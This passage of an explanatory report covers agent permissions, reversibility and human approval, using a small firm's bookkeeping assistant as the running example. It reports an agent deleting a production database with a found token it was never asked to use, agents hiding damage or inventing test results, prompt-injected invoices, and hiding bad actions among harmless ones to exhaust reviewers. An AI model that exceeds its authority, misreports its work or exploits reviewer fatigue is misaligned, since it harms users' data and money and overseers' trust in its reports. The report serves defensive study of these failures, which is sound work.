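| MiniScope | The agent cannot use a scope the user hasn't granted | 1–6% slower; users had to confirm 18–60% of requests in a simulation |
| PAuth | Blocked every attacking call in its tests | Every legitimate task in the tests still went through |

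These results aren't directly comparable. Zhu and colleagues evaluated how narrow the permissions were, how much delay the system added and how often users had to respond, while Shi and colleagues measured attacks. The comment on CaMeL's drawbacks comes from the developers of a rival system.

Progent's figures understate how well it can work, because the simulated user approved every expansion. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attacks succeeded. But the agent ran on GPT-4o, which is now very old. Against Claude Sonnet 4, which is newer but also long superseded, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. Better models therefore reduce the problem on their own, but the rules still stopped most of the remaining attacks.

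The benchmark also shows why checking inputs is better than removing whole tools. One older defence in the comparison asked a model which tools a task required and removed the others. It blocked more legitimate work than Progent and let more attacks through, because attackers can also use the tools a task needs. The bookkeeping assistant needs its payment tool, so any useful limit has to cover whom it pays and how much.

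All these systems depend on good rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for this dependence and warns that malicious tool results could lead it to relax its own restrictions. The approval step addresses that danger if whoever approves the changes pays attention. Progent also covers only tool calls, so an invoice containing injected instructions could still make the assistant tell the owner something false. MiniScope doesn't prevent misuse within a scope the user has already granted. PAuth's perfect score also calls for some caution because turning a loosely worded request into exact permissions can be ambiguous, as Surapani and colleagues point out.

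### What permissions still let through

Two permissions that look alike can give very different amounts of access. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their own services. To allow listing and creating permission grants in Microsoft's system, an administrator can choose between two permissions that Microsoft rates as equally privileged. One gives access to 11 endpoints (the addresses where a service accepts particular requests) and the other gives access to 355.

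Sometimes no single permission is the smallest that would let an agent do its task. For example, an agent that needs basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, can get it with either of two scopes. One allows changes and covers 286 operations across ten services, while the other is read-only but covers 565 operations across 27 services. The better choice depends on whether the user is more worried about damage or leaks. Xu found no single smallest permission for about 30% of tasks on Microsoft's system and 3.2% on Google's. Xu generated these tasks from the published tables, so the rates for real agents may be higher or lower.

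Six leading models chose among permissions in 1,708 tests. They nearly always avoided clearly excessive ones, but in 22.1% of cases they picked a permission when another was at least as safe on all four of Xu's risk measures. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission.

Limits can also disappear between the mandate and the credential. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the system records this correctly but issues a token for sending mail in general. The mail service accepts the token, and the agent can write to anyone. Their condition for avoiding this is that everything the software allows must also be something the user permitted. If P is the set of payments the owner's mandate permits and E is the set the payment system will accept, the condition is:

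E ⊆ P

A general "payments" scope with no further checks fails this condition, because E then includes a $50,000 payment to a stranger. The system can safely accept less than the mandate permits, though this delays some bill payments.

Authority can widen when agents delegate to one another. Surapani and colleagues examined three arrangements, including Amazon's Bedrock Agents, and found that none narrowed the user's authority at each step. In Bedrock, one agent calls another under permissions attached to its role, regardless of what the user requested.

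Even when each agent's permissions are correctly narrowed, together they can allow too much. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and asks two others to buy it. Each of them is limited to one item, so together they buy two. If the bookkeeping assistant gave two payment agents a daily cap of $40,000 each, the firm could lose $80,000 in a day. The agents need one shared record, and they must check the remaining allowance and reserve part of it in a single step, or both might claim the last $10,000. A payment that times out must also stay on the record until the bank confirms whether it went through, because a retry could pay the bill twice.

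The hardest problem is preventing individually harmless actions from combining into harm. The assistant may need to read a wage file to predict the account balance, and it may need to email suppliers, but emailing the file's contents would be a serious leak. Software can block combinations that someone has thought to forbid. Some systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey do this by recording earlier calls. Limiting what an agent can piece together from many permitted sources is much harder. Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of mechanism against seven requirements, and this was the only requirement that none of the ten covered more than partially.

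### Bounding the bookkeeper's losses

The owner can still limit the money at risk without solving these problems. Suppose the payment server enforces three rules on payments the assistant makes without approval: known payees only, at most $10,000 per payment, and at most $40,000 per day. If the day's payments are x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, then:

loss ≤ x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ $40,000

The first inequality holds because the bad payments are part of the total, so the bound applies even if every payment is wrong. The limit per payment couldn't guarantee this bound alone, since 30 payments of $10,000 come to $300,000.

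The 380 smaller invoices total about $300,000 a month, or roughly $14,300 per working day, so the assistant could handle nearly three times the usual daily amount before reaching the cap. The 20 larger invoices go to the owner and don't count towards the cap.

A daily limit caps the total loss only if somebody notices the bad payments quickly. At $40,000 a day, five days of bad payments would total $200,000, although the mandate's weekly limit of $80,000 would stop them after two. If the daily count resets at midnight, the assistant could also pay out $40,000 at 11:59 pm and another $40,000 two minutes later. Counting payments over the previous 24 hours prevents this.

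The rule about known payees blocks the forger's four invoices for $9,900, which would stay under the daily cap, as long as the forger's account isn't on the verified list. Most mistakes that remain, such as paying a duplicate invoice, send money to a real supplier who will probably return it. For this to work, the assistant must not be able to edit the list, raise the caps or spend money through any other tool.

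Several harms remain outside the bound:

- **Bills the assistant doesn't pay.** An assistant that stops working could cost the firm its electricity supply without spending anything. An attacker could also use up the day's allowance so that real bills go unpaid.
- **Knock-on costs.** Losing $40,000 the day before wages are due could cost the firm more than $40,000. The mandate's minimum balance helps only if the payment server enforces it.
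- **Payments the owner approves.** A misleading summary could persuade the owner to approve a large forged invoice.
- **Promises.** The assistant could agree to a price increase or cancel an order by email.
- **Lost or exposed records.** The assistant could delete invoices the firm needs for its taxes, or email the wage file to a stranger. Neither counts towards a limit measured in dollars, and the firm can't make the stranger forget what was in the file.

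## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

A dollar limit treats all payments of the same size alike, even though a regular supplier is far more likely than a forger to send the money back. Emails and file deletions also vary in how easily they can be undone. To decide how much freedom to give the assistant, the owner needs to know what it would take to reverse each kind of action as well as how much money it involves.

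### Four classes of action

| Class | What reversal takes | Bookkeeping examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly undoable | The system restores the earlier state | Changing an invoice's category in software that keeps every version; writing a draft email |
| Repairable at a cost | Somebody puts things right, for a fee or with some work | Paying a regular supplier twice; placing an order that carries a cancellation fee |
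| Recallable for a time | Reversal is easy until a deadline, then difficult or impossible | Scheduling a payment for tomorrow; moving a file to a trash folder that empties after 30 days |
| Irreversible | Nobody can undo the effects or make them good at acceptable cost | Emailing the wage file to a stranger; paying a thief who has already withdrawn the money |

One task can include several classes of action. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that controls when an agent's actions become final, gives the example of an agent booking a holiday. The agent can get a refund on the flight and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't take back the confirmation email. It should therefore send the email last, once every booking has succeeded.

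An action's class also depends on the circumstances. A deleted file can be restored exactly if there is a current backup. If the latest backup is a month old, the firm loses a month of changes, and if the only backup was on the same disk, it may lose everything. Some mail services hold an email for a few seconds after the user presses "send", during which the user can still cancel it. Once an outsider has read the email, sending it is irreversible.

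A payment can move through the last three classes within a week or two. Many American firms pay suppliers through the ACH network, a bank transfer system governed by Nacha's rules. The owner can cancel a scheduled payment before the bank sends it. After settlement, when the money has moved between the banks, the firm has five banking days to send a reversal. Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement* allows this only for particular errors, such as a duplicate, a wrong amount or a wrong recipient. According to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), the receiving bank doesn't have to process the reversal and can return it if the account holds too little money. Reversals therefore work best with honest recipients who still have the money. The owner's Friday list would reveal a duplicate in time to send a reversal, but a check of suppliers' statements at the end of the month often wouldn't.

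Many small reversible steps can add up to an irreversible change. Suppose the assistant alters a few supplier records every day and the firm keeps 30 days of backups. The owner could easily undo any of these changes the same day. After six weeks, though, the last backup from before the first change has expired, and the accountant may have filed a tax return based on the altered records.

Steps that are harmless on their own can also combine into a leak. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that investigates an outage by reading logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarising them and preparing a message to the engineers on duty. Only sending the message could expose the key. Cordon holds back outgoing messages and other external effects until it has checked the whole chain of steps that led to them. In 45 risky workflows, it stopped every violation before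 it took effect, while existing kinds of defence stopped 14. Chen and colleagues built their own versions of those defences, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

### Expected loss

A simple formula combines reversibility with the size of the action and the chance of a mistake:

expected loss = chance of error × (value at stake × unrecoverable share + cost of repair)

Compare a $600 invoice from a known supplier with a $15,000 transfer to a new account:

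| | $600, known supplier | $15,000, new account |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 1% | 5% |
| Unrecoverable share | 5% | 39% |
| Cost of repair | $60 | $500 |
| Loss if it goes wrong | $90 | $6,350 |
| Expected loss | $0.90 | $317.50 |

The chances of error are the firm's own rates of four bad invoices in 400 overall and one in 20 among the large ones. The repair costs and the 5% are guesses. The 39% comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which asks banks to freeze money that victims have sent to fraudsters. According to IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, banks froze $507 million of the $833 million at stake in 2025, or 61%. The true unrecoverable share is probably higher, because these figures cover only cases that reached the FBI and met its criteria, and frozen money doesn't always return to the victim. If the owner learns of the fraud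 a month later, when the real supplier complains, the whole $15,000 may be gone. The expected loss is then $775.

The $15,000 transfer is 25 times as large as the $600 invoice, but its expected loss is about 350 times as large. If the owner's time is worth $40 an hour, a three-minute check costs $2, which is more than even a perfect check of the invoice would save on average. A ten-minute call to the supplier, on a number the firm already had, costs less than $7 and would be worth making for the transfer even if such calls caught only one in 40 bad transfers.

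The formula gives an average, which can hide a single disastrous loss. A firm with $20,000 in the bank can absorb many 90-cent losses but might not survive losing $15,000 in the week it pays wages. For harms with no obvious dollar value, such as a leaked wage file, the owner has to decide directly whether the assistant should be able to cause them.

### Ways to make actions reversible

Testing reduces the chance of error, and a payment cap reduces the value at stake. Engineers can also make more of the damage recoverable and the repairs easier, often by keeping the old state. A snapshot is a copy of a whole system at one moment. Version control records each change to a set of files, so the owner can restore one spreadsheet without reverting the others. Soft deletion hides a file immediately but erases it only after a waiting period.

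Other methods postpone the effect. An assistant can write drafts, or work in a staging area where its changes stay separate from the real records until somebody accepts them. With delayed execution, the system accepts a command but waits before carrying it out, so the payment server could hold every payment for 48 hours. This helps only if someone looks at the payment in that time. A payment ordered on Monday would leave on Wednesday, two days before the owner reads the Friday list, so the owner would need a longer delay or a daily list.

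When an action has to take effect immediately in someone else's system, the assistant may need to offset it later with a second action, called a compensating transaction, such as cancelling a hotel booking. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem described a systematic way to use these in databases. They split a long job into steps, each with its own compensating step, and if the job fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. Compensation doesn't exactly restore the earlier state. The hotel may keep its fee, and someone may have acted on the booking before it was cancelled.

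Atomix combines compensation with delay. The holiday agent makes its reservations immediately, and Atomix cancels them if a later step fails. Atomix holds emails and money transfers until the whole job is ready to be finalized. It reports to the agent that the message is queued, so the agent can continue working. In one test, Atomix released all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 invalid ones. This result depends on each tool being classified correctly. If a programmer labels the email tool "reversible", Atomix will send the message immediately and be unable to recall it.

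Backups are the last resort, and they should be kept where the assistant can't reach them. If the same login can delete both the records and their backup, one mistake can destroy both. The owner should also practise restoring from the backup, since a copy that nobody knows how to use doesn't help much when wages are due.

### GoEX and what followed

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal to build undo into the software that runs an agent's actions. It argued that people often find it easier to judge a result than to check a proposed command, so an agent could act first if the user could reverse the action afterwards.

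GoEX looks up a reverse action for each action the agent takes. If none is stored, a language model writes one. For files and databases, GoEX can test both actions on a small copy to see whether the second reverses the first. It can also use version control for files, or leave a database change uncommitted until the user accepts it. These options provide stronger guarantees than an undo command written by a model.

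When an action can't be undone, GoEX limits the possible damage instead. For example, an agent asked to send a Slack message receives the user's Slack credential but not their bank credential. Patil and colleagues recognise that sending an email isn't really reversible. They suggest that a user might tolerate a pizza going to the wrong address but not want the agent to deal with their bank at all.

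The GoEX paper also acknowledges that an undo written by a model is not guaranteed to work. GoEX records whether each one worked and aims to let the model be wrong at most once. That is reasonable for renaming files but not for a $15,000 transfer. Deleting a Slack message, one of the paper's examples of an undo, does not reverse the message's effect if someone has already read it. The paper also concedes that for some work, such as an audit report, it may be better to check the process than the result. Bookkeeping is similar, because a payment to a forger looks just like a payment to a supplier.

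Later systems prepared for failure more systematically. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM writes its compensating actions while planning the job. STRATUS, which repairs cloud computing systems, keeps a list of what its agents have done and reverses any set of changes that worsens the system's condition. *POLAR* criticises both because people can audit the recovery only after it has run. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run for long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

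### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking-management software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database dates the loss of the company's production database, the live one customers depended on, to 24 April 2026. The founder described what happened in a post the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

An agent from the coding company Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account. The agent sent one command, which deleted the production database in about nine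 seconds.

The backups seemed to be gone too. Crane wrote that Railway stored them in the same volume, and that the most recent copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

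Railway could restore the data because it also kept disaster backups at another site. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) says Crane reported on Sunday that Railway's chief executive had stepped in and that the company had restored the data within 30 minutes. Railway's explanation of the ordinary backups differs slightly from Crane's. Its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), says that the deletion spread to the backup records and made the backups look unavailable. Both agree that PocketOS got its data back. In terms of the formula, the unrecoverable share was close to zero, but the cost of repair was still high.

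Delayed deletion was probably the most important missing safeguard. If a person deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, but the older API that the agent used erased it immediately. With the same delay there, Crane could have reversed the deletion himself, whether the cause was a bad guess, a thief or a typing error. A narrower token would have prevented this deletion, but not one by an agent whose job included deleting volumes. An ordinary confirmation step wouldn't have been enough either, since an agent can confirm its own command. Crane called for confirmations that an agent can't complete, such as one sent to a person by text message.

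Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions made through the API could now be undone for 48 hours. It also began delaying the deletion of backups.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Such explanations are unreliable, but if this one is right, the agent misclassified the deletion. Its instructions included a rule against irreversible commands, but the rule could help only if the agent recognised that a command was irreversible.

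In a well-known earlier case, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted data from a production database in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones and improving its rollback system.

### What 290 reports of file damage show

Single cases can't show how often people recover from an agent's mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 identified a weakness. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory.

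Among the reports where the outcome was known, 31% of users could recover easily and 29% needed substantial effort. The other 40% couldn't recover fully, with 23% losing all the affected data and 17% losing some of it. People are probably more likely to post about a disaster than about a mistake they fixed in a minute, so these shares don't apply to agents' mistakes in general.

The agents often didn't help find the damage. In 68% of the reports that covered the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11% it gave a false account, for example by inventing test results. The model's own errors were a cause in 168 of the 290 reports, failures in the surrounding software in 218, and users' approval habits in 105; many reports had more than one cause. A common software failure was checking the text of a command instead of its effect, so that a rule against the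 usual delete command, for example, doesn't stop an agent from deleting the same file with a short Python program.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that stores the agent's changes separately and leaves the original files alone until the user accepts the changes. The agent can't accept them itself. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, and the agent can return to any earlier snapshot. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens files that the access rules don't already cover.

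The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it saw the changes but thought they were a normal part of the task. For example, it accepted a deployment script that copied a project's source code and then deleted the original. The real files were still intact, so a user could have rejected the changes, but the experiment didn't test whether users would notice them.

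YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 routine tasks, users had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task with it and 0.9 times without it, while Claude Code succeeded about equally often (99% with it, 98% without). The projects in the damage tests had at most 41 lines of code, which kept the lists of changes short. A list of 3,000 changed files would be harder for both the agent and the user to check.

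The firm could do the same with its invoice records. The assistant could sort and correct them in a staging area all month, and the owner could review the combined changes before the accountant needs them. The firm has much less room to do this with payments, because holding one long enough to review it carefully may make it late.

### Penalising side effects in training

Before language models could act, some researchers tried to train agents to avoid irreversible effects on their own. Most of this work used reinforcement learning in small simulated worlds, where a typical mistake was to push a box into a corner that the agent couldn't get it out of.

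Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty called relative reachability in 2018. It compares the agent's current situation with a baseline, such as the situation if the agent had done nothing:

penalty = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(current, s))

R measures how easily the agent can reach state s, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (immediate). For example, if the boxes have four possible arrangements and the agent could reach all four before the push but only three after it, the penalty is 1/4, ignoring the time it takes to reach them. The designers subtract a multiple of this penalty from the agent's reward.

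Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues developed soon afterwards, uses goals instead of states. It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals:

penalty = average over goals i of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(no action)|

Here Qᵢ is how well the agent could expect to do at goal i from then on. Even randomly chosen goals worked well in small worlds. Because the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, it also discourages the agent from acquiring power it doesn't need.

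Both methods depend heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may try to stop other people from changing anything. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, the agent may undo its own good work. For instance, an agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt might put it back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids this problem but can miss harm that arrives later. With either method, the agent does nothing if the penalty is too large and ignores the penalty if it is too small.

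Neither method has become a standard part of training language models. Nobody can list all the possible states of an office to average over them, and estimating an assistant's ability to achieve hundreds of other goals before every tool call would be slow and unreliable. The penalties also can't distinguish a harmful irreversible action from one the owner wants. For example, they would count against paying a genuine invoice, which permanently reduces what the firm can do with its money, even though paying it is part of the assistant's job.

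## Approval by a person

The owner can often tell which payments the firm wants, whereas a penalty on side effects does not make that distinction. The usual way to get the owner's judgment is an approval gate, which holds an action until a person or an automated reviewer allows it. If the reviewer is a person, every request takes some of their time, and the gate protects the firm only if they notice what is wrong.

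### When a request is worth the owner's time

Let L be the expected loss if the assistant acts without asking, c the owner's catch rate, and k the cost of asking. The assistant should ask if the loss the owner would prevent is greater than the cost of asking:

c × L > k

The expected loss was $0.90 for a $600 invoice from a known supplier and $317.50 for a $15,000 transfer to a new account. A three-minute check costs $2 if the owner's time is worth $40 an hour. If the owner catches 70% of bad payments, checking the small invoice prevents an average loss of 63 cents, so the assistant should pay it without asking. Checking the transfer prevents an average loss of $222 and would be worthwhile even if the owner caught only one bad transfer in 100.

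Asking for approval takes time and can cause other losses. A supplier may charge a late fee while a request waits, and the owner may refuse a good payment by mistake. For harms without an obvious price, the owner can require approval regardless of the formula's result.

This kind of reasoning long predates language models. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz discussed when software should act and when it should leave a decision to the user, using a Microsoft Research system for scheduling meetings as the example. The test above considers one request at a time and treats c as fixed, but a person who has just approved 80 harmless invoices probably won't read the next one as carefully as the first.

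### How fatigue changes the test

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests closely after approving many harmless ones. It gives each request an extra cost, because asking about one payment weakens the owner's checking of the others. If d is the fall in the catch rate that one more request causes, and M is the total expected loss on the other requests, the test becomes:

c × L > k + d × M

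Turan (2026) simulated this effect in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 actions that a coding agent might take, 83 of which Turan had labelled dangerous. Software gave each action a risk score and referred those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes until the number of requests reached a fixed capacity. After that, the reviewer's reliability fell by two percentage points with each additional request, to a minimum of 20%.

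| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Software that refers too few actions to a person lets dangerous ones through without review, but referring too many exhausts the reviewer. An attacker can exploit that exhaustion by hiding one bad action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the software referred most routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the bad one approved 40% of the time. When it referred only about a quarter of them, the attack didn't work until there were about 100 harmless actions.

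This is a model, not a human study, and the result that more oversight can be less safe follows from the fatigue curve Turan assumed. The best review shares in the table are high because two thirds of the actions were dangerous. At the firm, only one invoice in 100 is bad, so the owner should review a much smaller share. The curve also doesn't account for rest, although a real owner can recover overnight.

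The model can still help with deciding which invoices to review. Suppose the owner reviews invoices once a week, starts each session with a catch rate of 70%, and tires after 25 invoices in the way Turan assumed. Suppose also that ten of the month's smaller invoices come from new payees, and that these include two of the three small bad ones. The third is a duplicate from a regular supplier. If every bad payment is a total loss, the options compare as follows:

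| What the owner reviews | Average catch rate | Hours a month | Expected loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 largest invoices | 70% | 1 | $6,900 |
| The 20 largest and the 10 from new payees | 70% | 1.5 | $5,800 |
| All 400, if the owner never tired | 70% | 20 | $5,200 |
| All 400, with fatigue | 39% | 20 | $10,600 |

Reviewing the other 370 invoices isn't worthwhile even for an owner who never tires, since it takes $740 of time to prevent about $550 of losses. With fatigue, each of those 370 requests prevents an average of 83 cents in losses but costs $2 in time and about $14 in losses from weaker checking of the 30 invoices that matter most. An owner who insists on seeing all 400 could reduce the expected loss to about $5,500 by putting those 30 at the start of each week's session.

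### What people catch

A catch rate of 70% may be optimistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study and answered the agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

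The setting was artificial because the testers weren't working on their own projects and approving the command had no consequences for them. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. An owner protecting the firm's money would probably read more carefully. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, although it could partly reflect differences between people who had long sessions and people who had short ones. Anthropic also ran the experiment and used it to justify a change to a product it sells.

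If the owner's catch rate were as low as 13.6%, reviewing the 30 selected invoices would prevent about $2,300 of losses a month, compared with $11,600 at a catch rate of 70%. The review would still be well worth the hour and a half it takes, but the owner's approval would be very weak evidence that an invoice was genuine.

Anthropic found that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most prompts concern harmless actions, so even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. People may also reject a plan only because they want something done differently. The difference suggests that people pay more attention to plans, but it doesn't show how often they catch dangerous actions in either.

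There is some evidence from real projects that people approve AI work more readily as they gain experience reviewing it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people who each reviewed such code at least ten times. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' first tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their last tenth, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the same months, so the reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general.

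Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results better than a justified increase in trust, partly because reviewers commented less. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. The researchers did not measure the code's quality directly and acknowledge that it may have improved.

### Rules set in advance

If people get tired of answering requests, they could set standing rules in advance that allow a kind of action, forbid it or require the assistant to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether such rules help people with no software background.

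The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and errands. For everyone, the assistant attempted the same 18 actions, of which eleven were necessary for the tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. In another group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The last group set standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

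| Design | Participants | Requests per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model decides which actions to refer | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Participant's own standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked less overreach than the design with a model did, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

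The main reason was that 114 of the 140 rules (81%) were "ask" rules, which put off the decision until the assistant made its request. People then usually said yes. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, 133 had a participant's approval. People with standing rules approved 67% of the requests for overreach they saw, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. The experiment doesn't explain this difference. Perhaps having set a rule made people feel that they had already been careful.

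"Ask" was a poor choice even where the right answer was simple. Every attempt to read private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without hindering the tasks, but only ten of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Standing rules also didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time people spent setting them. Participants felt highly in control under all three designs, so owners' sense of control isn't good evidence that they are protected.

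The experiment was limited because it was a simulation in which nobody could lose real money or privacy. The four categories were also coarse, so a rule never to spend money would have blocked the lounge pass but also the airport ride the user had asked for. Yan recruited more people for the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, so some of its members weren't randomly assigned. Among the 94 people from the randomised stage, standing rules still blocked 25 points less overreach than approving every action. The later recruitment doesn't explain the result, although only 16 of those 94 people had standing rules.

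Counting every approved case of overreach as a failure is also a problem. The researcher's script determined which actions were outside the task, but someone who approves a lounge pass may have decided that they want one. In all three groups, more than 80% of the people asked about an unrequested call to the airport approved it. Buying a lounge pass that the user agreed to is much less serious than paying a forged invoice.

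In Yan's study, people who approved every action blocked about 60% of overreach, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. But seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, while each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of ordinary ones. Bad invoices are also rare, so Yan's figure probably overstates the share the owner would catch.

The owner should therefore decide as much as possible in advance through standing rules. "Never pay an account that isn't on the verified list" blocks a forger even when the owner is tired, while "ask me about anything unusual" depends on the owner's attention at the time. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as one that covers messages to a single recipient, and a countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action, but neither has been tested.

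### How people supervise agents at work

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and had Claude classify them. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

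If the last figure is roughly right, an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask about once every 125 calls. Its user would have plenty of attention for each request. A bookkeeping assistant would have to ask more often because much of its work is making payments.

These figures are rough. They cover one company's models, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering. Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound. Involvement fell as tasks became harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. It's hard for a person to approve every step of a task with hundreds of steps.

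People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, but by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic concludes that, with experience, people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. It argues that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

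This interpretation is reasonable, but interruptions are weak evidence of safety. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. These figures don't show how often users stop a harmful action in time.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 57% watched their agent's output and intervened when needed. But 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. Among developers who reviewed code carefully, the share was nearly as high, at 61%. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close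 review, and they showed no sign of compensating with other safeguards.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. What developers reported may differ from what they do.

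### Do agents push people out of oversight?

Mitchell and colleagues argue in their 2026 position paper that supervising agents weakens the skills needed to supervise them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). An agent's user has to get their own work done while judging a fast stream of actions, and they get less and less practice at the work itself.

The paper also describes how training could make this worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on those approvals will reward confident, skimmable summaries, which will make it even easier for users to approve without thinking. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper presents it as a potential problem and doesn't demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

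One objection is that people will adapt, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long task. The objection still has some force because experienced users do change how they supervise. Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that better explanations don't help someone too tired to read them. They therefore ask employers to provide breaks, rotate reviewers, and make sure that whoever approves an action doesn't benefit from its going ahead.

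There are several proposals for making approval work better, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

The owner could approve a plan instead of each action. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, but it comes from ordinary use, not from a comparison of how much harm each method prevents. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people edited an agent's plan for everyday tasks and then helped carry it out, although the agent ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model. *Cocoa* (2024), which presents a system for planning and working alongside an agent, cites research in which involving users during execution improved the agent's performance but demanded a lot of mental effort.

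A person who approves a plan can also miss problems with individual actions. An owner might reasonably approve "Pay the 92 invoices that match an order" without knowing that one invoice has a forger's account number on it. The payment software still has to check each payment, and the assistant has to go back to the owner if it departs from the plan.

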